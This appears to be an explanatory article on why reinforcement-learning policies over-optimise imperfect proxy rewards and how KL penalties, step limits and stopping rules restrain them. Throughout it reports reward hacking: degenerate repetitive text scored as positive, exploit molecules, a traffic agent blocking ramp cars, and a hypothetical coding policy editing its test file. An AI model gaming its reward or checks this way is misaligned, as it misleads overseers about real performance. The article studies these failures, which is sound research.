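# Runaway optimisation in trained policies, and how KL penalties and other limits restrain it

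## What is a policy being optimised for, and what can hold it back?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The system chooses its actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in every situation. A simulated robot's policy assigns probabilities to movements of its joints. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, working one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

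In language models, this kind of training usually comes last. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why they go further. Good written answers are expensive, and it is hard to capture tone or harmlessness in a single correct response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

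### From a preference to a number

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first language models trained on such comparisons, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The goal was for it to continue a passage of fiction in a positive and happy way. Labellers saw an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the happiest.

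No one could judge the two million continuations that the training run would produce. The team therefore trained another network, on as few as 5,000 of these choices, to predict which continuation a person would pick. This network is a reward model. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y), and the scores translate into predicted choices as follows:

$$P(\text{people choose } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

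With two candidates instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which most later work uses. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five to every score leaves them unchanged.

The true reward is what the designers want, in this case continuations that a careful reader would find happy, coherent and in keeping with the story. Nobody can measure that during training, so training instead maximises a measurable proxy reward, which here is the reward model's score.

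What a policy is optimised for can differ from what its designers want for several reasons. Human choices are noisy. When the researchers labelled the same items, they agreed on the best of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Labellers may also respond to something other than what the designers intended. In a companion experiment on summarisation, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were looking for copying because it was quick to check.

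Some tasks allow a verifiable reward, a proxy that a program can compute without a learned model. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, describes this as the same training loop with a verification function in place of the reward model. The reward is still a proxy wherever the test is narrower than the goal, since code can pass every test and still fail in use.

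### The training loop

The loop has four steps.

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 continuations per batch.
2. The reward model, or the test, scores each response.
3. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses with better scores become more probable.
4. The updated policy generates a new batch, and the process repeats. Two million continuations come to roughly 2,000 rounds.

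"Better" in the third step means better than expected. The algorithm estimates an advantage Â for each action, which is the amount by which its result beat the policy's usual result in that situation. In the simplest version it then climbs the gradient of

$$\text{average over the batch of } \hat{A} \cdot \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The true reward appears nowhere in the loop.

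### Too fast and too far

Optimisation can run away in two ways, and they have different causes.

A policy can change too fast during training. The advantage estimates from a batch of data hold only for policies close to the one that generated it. Generating data takes time and compute, which is a reason to take many gradient steps on each batch. But as the policy changes, it begins to favour behaviour that appears rarely or never in the batch, and the estimates become unreliable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking many steps on the same batch often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

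"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared training with and without restraints on the updates, using seven simulated robotics tasks and three runs of a million time steps on each. Scores were scaled so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without restraints averaged −0.39, and the best restrained version averaged 0.82. The negative average came from a single task, a running figure called the half cheetah, where the trained policy scored far below a random one. The policies were trained and judged on the same simulator score, so a faulty proxy cannot explain the collapse.

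A policy can also move too far over many updates, even when each one is modest and well supported by fresh data. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judgement with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and rewarded the policy according to the classifier's confidence that a text was positive. With nothing to keep the policy close to its starting point, it gave the same continuation to three unrelated passages of fiction: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. The team trained its policies with PPO, which Schulman and colleagues had introduced to keep single updates small, but that did not prevent this result.

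The two failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. A policy that moves too fast tends to lose measured reward, so the problem shows up in the training curve. In the sentiment run, the measured reward was close to its maximum, and someone would have had to read the samples to notice the problem.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in the proxy reward lower the true reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists its signs in language models, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. Reward hacking is a closely related term for behaviour that scores well by exploiting the proxy's errors. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as occurring when the proxy and true reward are correlated on the states and actions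 that a starting policy visits, but the correlation breaks down under optimisation. By this definition, a proxy that is good for the starting policy can be useless once that policy has been trained.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Limiting movement requires a measure of it. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

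$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that a model, before reinforcement learning, continues a certain passage cheerfully with probability 0.1 and gloomily with probability 0.9, and that training brings both to 0.5. Taking P as the trained policy and Q as the original,

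$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.805 - 0.294 = 0.51 \text{ nats.}$$

Swapping P and Q gives 0.37 nats. KL divergence is asymmetric, which is one reason it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

The direction matters because P supplies the weights in the sum. With the trained policy as P, the divergence becomes large when training makes a behaviour likely that the original model almost never showed. It grows much less when training removes a behaviour that the original model often showed. This direction is known as reverse KL, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how training code computes the divergence, describes it as the traditional one for language models. From here on, "KL divergence" means reverse KL unless another direction is named. It is also convenient to estimate: the trained policy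 generates responses, both models assign probabilities to them, and the differences between the log-probabilities are averaged.

A simple example shows what a divergence in nats means for whole responses. If a policy produces only the happiest one in 22,000 of the original model's continuations and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, its divergence from the original is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment policy move 10 nats from its starting point. They allowed 6 nats, which corresponds to about one in 400, for a policy trained to write vivid descriptions.

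### Two things to be close to

The remedies for both failures penalise the policy for changing, but they measure the change from different points. A penalty on divergence from the previous policy slows change, though a policy that moves slowly enough can still end up anywhere. Penalising divergence from a fixed reference policy discourages the policy from moving far from that reference and, like a spring, keeps pulling it back even after it has stopped moving.

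Step limits restrict how far a policy can move from the previous policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) caps the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update, and PPO achieves a similar effect with less computation. Both papers weight the divergence by the old policy's probabilities rather than the new policy's. A KL penalty can instead measure divergence from a fixed reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The divergence is multiplied by β, which sets the penalty's strength, and the result is subtracted from the reward.

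Training on human preferences commonly uses both limits at once. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO compares each token's probability with its probability under the previous policy, and the reward already includes a penalty for divergence from the reference policy. The term "trust region" is used for both limits, so a reader has to check which policy the region is centred on. In the work on step limits, it surrounds the previous policy and moves along with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead calls the reference penalty "the trust region of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes it as a trust-region penalty.

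### Where the reference penalty came from

KL control began as a branch of control theory, in which a controller maximises reward minus its divergence from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. The paper's two applications are melodies and molecules, although Lambert's textbook describes this first use as dialogue.

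For the melodies, they trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of the notes were in excessively repeated stretches. The team then based a reward on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps. They knew the rules captured only part of what makes a tune pleasant, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. Ψ-learning, an earlier method they drew on, had used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior. They used the frozen copy instead to preserve what the network had learned from real songs.

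Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher than the old. For comparison, the team trained a network on the rules alone, without the penalty. By the end, the frozen copy assigned that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 0.026 per note. Random choice among the 38 available actions would give the same figure, so the network had lost what it learned from the songs.

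In the molecule experiment, the reward favoured valid, easily synthesised, drug-like compounds. The team found that the network could exploit it by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or long chains of carbon. They patched the reward by hand, but the final model still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Its share of valid outputs rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, while a standard index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon was already very probable under the frozen copy, so the penalty did little to discourage it.

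Ziegler and colleagues carried the idea over to pretrained language models and human preferences. Writing ρ for the original model, they trained on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

and gave the added term three jobs. It keeps the policy's outputs varied. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, since the reward model had learned from the original model's text. And it forms part of the task itself: labellers judged only the mood of a continuation, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. With the penalty in place, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases.

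An accident during the project showed the penalty's effect separately from the reward's. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was optimised for the lowest ratings. The bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, in such a way that the policy still stayed close to natural language. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only such text, in fluent English, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

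## Why does pushing harder on an imperfect reward eventually do harm?

The sign bug inverted the reward, but most proxy rewards rise and fall with the true reward across the behaviour that people have looked at. A policy trained on one usually improves at first. The puzzle is why the improvement can then stop and reverse.

The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches situations where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. In the causal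 variant, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial variant, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. Several of these can occur in one training run, but not all of them make the true reward fall.

### Noise makes gains smaller than they look

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional variant, the proxy is the true reward plus random noise. A reward model roughly fits this description, because labellers disagree and the model has learned from a limited number of their choices. The highest-scoring responses then owe their scores partly to quality and partly to noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

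If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of a proxy gain that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var(true)}}{\mathrm{Var(true)} + \mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

If the proxy is the true reward plus unrelated noise, the share of a proxy gain that is real equals the slope of the line that best predicts the true reward from the proxy. That slope is their covariance divided by the proxy's variance. Since the noise is unrelated to the true reward, the covariance is Var(true) and the proxy's variance is Var(true) + Var(noise). If the true reward has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the share is 80%, so a response that scores 5 points above average on the proxy is about 4 points above average in true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain is real.

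Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. If both variances are 1, the best of 10 responses scores about 2.2 points above average, of which 1.1 reflect real quality. For the best of 100 the figures are 3.5 and 1.8, and for the best of 10,000 they are 5.4 and 2.7. Quality keeps rising with n, even as the gap between score and quality widens.

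The real share can never be negative, so under these assumptions noise slows improvement but cannot reverse it, and any decline must have another cause. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous, the real share can shrink towards zero at the top of the range.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning gives the right discount for each score. But this correction changes what a policy learns only where some scores are noisier than others, because discounting every score by the same 20% leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

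### Answers longer than any in the data

A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and training can push the policy out of that range. Suppose, for example, that people have compared answers of between 50 and 150 words, and that longer answers in this range are better because they cover more of the question. Suppose also that beyond 300 words, extra text only wastes the reader's time. Let the true reward be 6L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. A reward model that fits a straight line to the comparisons could learn 4L + 1.

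| Length in words | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 7 | 6.75 |
| 300 | 13 | 9 |
| 600 | 25 | 0 |

Within the range of the data, the line is never off by more than a quarter of a point, and it would do very well on held-out comparisons of the same kind. A policy trained on this proxy improves until its answers reach 300 words, then gets worse. The decline doesn't show up in the proxy reward, which keeps rising by four points for every extra hundred words.

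Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this case to an insufficient model, which is too simple to be accurate outside the region where it was fitted. The relationship can also change between regions. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The repetitive text that the sentiment classifier scored wrongly was also very different from the reviews used to train it.

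*Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Typical outputs avoid these failures, but hard optimisation moves a policy away from typical outputs. This is the main argument for keeping the policy close to its reference.

### Padding and tampering

Length can mislead a reward model even when answers stay within the familiar range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to illustrate the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better because they have more to convey. A reward model can learn to favour length, and the policy can then produce longer answers that contain no more information. For example, padding an 80-word answer to 140 words keeps it within the familiar range but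 does not improve it.

Unlike with plain noise, the policy acts on the feature. Picking the longer of two existing answers is a reasonable way to find the more informative one, but once a writer lengthens answers to get picked, length is a much weaker sign of how informative they are. Gao and colleagues expected this variant to look like the regressional one in their experiments, with quality lagging behind the score. Quality falls only if the padding itself does harm, for instance by burying the useful part of the answer.

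In the adversarial variant, an agent responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the agent changes something that affects the score but that the designers had treated as fixed. A coding policy rewarded for passing tests would fit this description if it edited the test file.

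In 2022 Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial behaviour in their experiments, because they judged their models too weak for it. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of it, and cautioned that the trends they had measured might then no longer hold. A curve that fits weak policies well is therefore still a poor guide to how strong ones will behave.

### What the reward leaves out

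A proxy can measure everything it covers perfectly and still do harm if it leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world described by several attributes, all of which people value but only some of which the proxy covers. Because resources are limited, past some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

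One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a true reward of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first. With all four at 5, the true reward reaches its maximum of 20, but the proxy is only 10 and can still grow. If no attribute can go below zero, optimisation ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, and the true reward has fallen to 14.1, below where it started. The system loses the most true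 reward per point of proxy gained at the end, where raising revenue and engagement from 7 to 7.07 adds 0.14 to the proxy but removes a total of 2 points from diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is general. If optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true reward below any given level. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm.

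The theorem concerns optimisation carried to its end, so it gives no estimate of how soon the decline begins. It fits the fiction experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, where coherence was one of the attributes the reward omitted.

The paper offers two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. In practice, designers don't have a list of what they left out, so they try to do this by restricting change in general. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy is a broadly similar restriction. The second remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond.

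### How good would a proxy have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still safe to maximise. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

One illustration is a robot whose owner cares equally about having the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because no choice with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not.

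That safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, 1 to 0.9, but the true reward scores the second higher, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that come close to the best proxy score does not help, nor does restricting it to nearly deterministic ones.

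Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of policies against the proxy even if training would never reach either one, and a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. The theorem rules out guaranteeing safety through the design of the reward alone. If the proxy ranks policies any differently from the true reward, protection has to come from restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

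Even a small error in the reward can be enough to cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment with a terminal goal, worth a large reward M, and an instrumental goal that is a useful step towards it. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20. After reaching the terminal goal, an agent must stay in an ordinary state for a very long time before it can try again, so its average reward is low. The best possible policy under the proxy is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal and receive M/20 at every step. Because the environment was built to produce this failure, it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

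### A good direction until the policy meets a wall

None of this explains why the true reward so often rises before it falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account for decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action a in each state s, with later steps counting for less:

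$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each occupancy measure entry times the corresponding reward. Geometrically, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in space. Improving a policy means moving its occupancy measure through the solid in that direction.

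The proxy and the true reward point in different directions, with an angle θ between them. If θ is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's direction inside the solid also raises the true reward. But the solid has limits, because probabilities cannot fall below zero or exceed one. When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward.

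A walk on a flat field works the same way. Let the proxy reward be the distance walked north and the true reward the distance walked north-west, so that θ is 45 degrees. Each metre north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. The walker then reaches a wall and follows it in a direction 60 degrees east of north. Each metre along the wall adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. If the true reward had been the distance walked north-east, each metre along the same wall would have added 0.97 to it. So a turn can make the true reward fall, but it doesn't always.

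Optimisation usually reaches many boundaries of the feasible region, and its path turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that when a policy always takes the steepest available path, each turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. The path bends further from the proxy's original direction, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer optimisation continues. A fall is less likely when θ, the angle between the proxy and true rewards, is small.

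### Stopping in time

Overfitting in supervised learning is a closely related problem. A network trained on a fixed set of examples at first improves on both those examples and new ones, but later its error on new examples rises while its error on the training examples keeps falling. Performance on the training examples is the proxy, and performance on new examples is the real goal. A common remedy is early stopping, in which practitioners hold back a validation set and end training when performance on it starts to get worse.

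The same remedy would work for over-optimisation if the true reward were as easy to check. In supervised learning the validation answers are already known, but measuring the true reward of a new policy usually requires people to read fresh outputs. More data of the same sort also doesn't help in the way it does with overfitting, because the reward model will make the same mistakes however many new responses the policy generates.

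Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward during training. It says to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

J is the expected proxy reward and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that no choice of policy can affect. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. In the field, this is 1 while the walker heads north and 0.5 along the wall. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so the rule stops the walker at the wall.

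The sine comes from the worst case. If the path has turned away from the proxy by some angle, the true reward could lie up to θ from the proxy on the opposite side. Once the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, the next step would lower at least one possible true reward. The rule stops there, even if the actual true reward is a different one. It would stop the walker at the wall even if the true reward pointed north-east and the largest gains were still ahead.

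Applying the rule requires an upper bound on θ, which amounts to knowing how wrong the proxy could be. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as unrestrained optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from what is known about how the reward was learned. The rule also requires the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments, and the estimates are noisy.

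They tested the account on small artificial problems: grids, cliffs, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random reward functions and made a series of proxies by gradually blending one into the other. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing the strength of a term that keeps the policy random, so each "stopping point" was a setting of that term, not a moment in training. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not carry over to reward models trained on human preferences.

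The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend such methods mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They also derive a penalty for finding the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies, not just those along one training path. This penalty applies to the part of the occupancy measure that does not point in the proxy's direction, and it grows stronger as θ increases.

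### More capable agents

Training for longer is only one way to push harder on a reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, also varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point.

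In one traffic task, an agent controlled the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the joining cars altogether. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway kept their speed, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The smaller agents' behaviour gave little reason to expect this.

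Longer training could also do harm. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying, the proxy and true rewards rose together early in training and then diverged. Using larger networks with this proxy did not lower the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad by comparing proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent, early in training and at its highest proxy score. In most of the cases they examined, the correlation was clearly positive at both points, yet the true reward still fell. The exception was the highway merge, the paper's most striking example, where the correlation was negative and a check against the true reward could have revealed the problem.

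These experiments used small networks and hand-written rewards, and some of the true rewards are debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" goal was low cost. The experiments are good evidence that decline can be sudden, but they cannot show how sudden it would be in a large language model. They also complicate the comparison with overfitting, because making a network much larger often reduces overfitting, whereas a larger network made the problem worse in five of these nine cases.

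Since the change could come without warning, the team tried to detect it by measuring how much each agent's choices differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. One measure, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence), scored 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another, based on how much the distance varied during a run, scored 88.1% on the pandemic task and 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. Distance from a trusted policy gave some indication of whether an agent had gone wrong, but how much depended on the task and the measure used.

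## How does a KL penalty hold a policy back?

With a KL penalty in place, training on a prompt x looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r is the proxy reward, π_ref is the reference policy and the first term is the policy's average proxy reward. With β at zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With a very large β, the best policy is almost the same as the reference. For any β in between, the problem has an exact solution.

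### The best policy under the penalty

Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, derives the solution in a few lines. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can join the reward in a single average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, gives a distribution π*:

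$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π*.

In words, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two responses a and b:

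$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \cdot e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

A one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by 1.28 when β is 4, by 2.72 when β is 1 and by 7.39 when β is 0.5. Only differences in reward matter, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons. A response that the reference never gives stays at probability zero, but language models give nearly every response some positive probability, so the penalty completely rules out very few responses.

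### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is acceptable, B is better, and C is an exploit that the reward model scores far too highly. The reference policy gives C one time in a thousand.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.399 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 6 | −5 |

The formula for π* gives the best policy at each strength of penalty:

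| β | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.003 | 1.47 | 1.44 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.592 | 0.081 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.861 | 5.42 | −4.05 | 5.6 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because probability moves from A to B. C also becomes more likely, but it is still too rare to do much damage. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, C rises from 8% of responses to 86%.

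The change is sudden because β appears in an exponent. The odds of C against B start at 1 to 399. C's proxy reward is 4 points higher, so the penalised solution multiplies those odds by exp(4/β). That multiplier is 2.7 at β = 4, 7.4 at β = 2, 55 at β = 1 and 2,981 at β = 0.5, because halving β squares the multiplier. C overtakes B when the multiplier passes 399, which happens as β falls below about 0.67.

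The KL penalty on an exploit also grows slowly with the exploit's rarity. Making a one-in-a-thousand response certain produces a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however harmful the response is. At β = 1 the penalty is 6.9 points of reward, more than C's 4-point advantage over B. At β = 0.5 it is 3.5 points, so the exploit gives a net gain.

As β falls, the mean true reward peaks well before C takes over. The derivative of mean true reward with respect to 1/β equals the covariance between the proxy and true rewards across the current policy's responses, so lowering β raises the mean true reward only while that covariance is positive. Here the covariance is positive at the reference and reaches zero at a β of about 2.1, when C still makes up less than 1% of responses. Someone who read a hundred samples at that point could easily see no exploit.

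### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior probability is proportional to the prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the likelihood. π* is then the posterior, which training approximates.

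They illustrate this with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the best policy is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive, their posterior odds are 3 to 1. At β = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1, as if the evidence were counted twice. At β = 2 they are about 1.7 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as giving a modest update and a weak one as leading the policy to treat the evidence as close to absolute truth.

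The reward must be zero or less for exp(reward) to be a probability. This is a small restriction, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged.

On the Bayesian reading, training can go wrong because the target distribution is bad or because the policy fails to reach it. In the three-response example, the target at β = 0.5 is bad, and a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably. Ziegler and colleagues saw the second problem when they used a sentiment classifier as the reward. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could estimate the best attainable result by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). After two million training continuations, their policy was still well short of that result, although longer training closed most of the gap. Stopping training early may therefore make a given β look safer than it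 is.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy gives only the top-scoring responses, so the objective itself removes diversity even when the reward is perfect. They also cite Generative Distributional Control, which trains towards a similar target by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction. It isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results. They conclude that penalised training succeeds because it brings the policy close to a target distribution.

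That argument doesn't settle how to choose β, and the paper concedes that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on such settings. The argument also doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward during training rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. And a Bayesian update can mislead when its evidence is poor. In the example, the reward model's score of 6 for C counts as very strong evidence for a harmful response.

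### Estimating the divergence

Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

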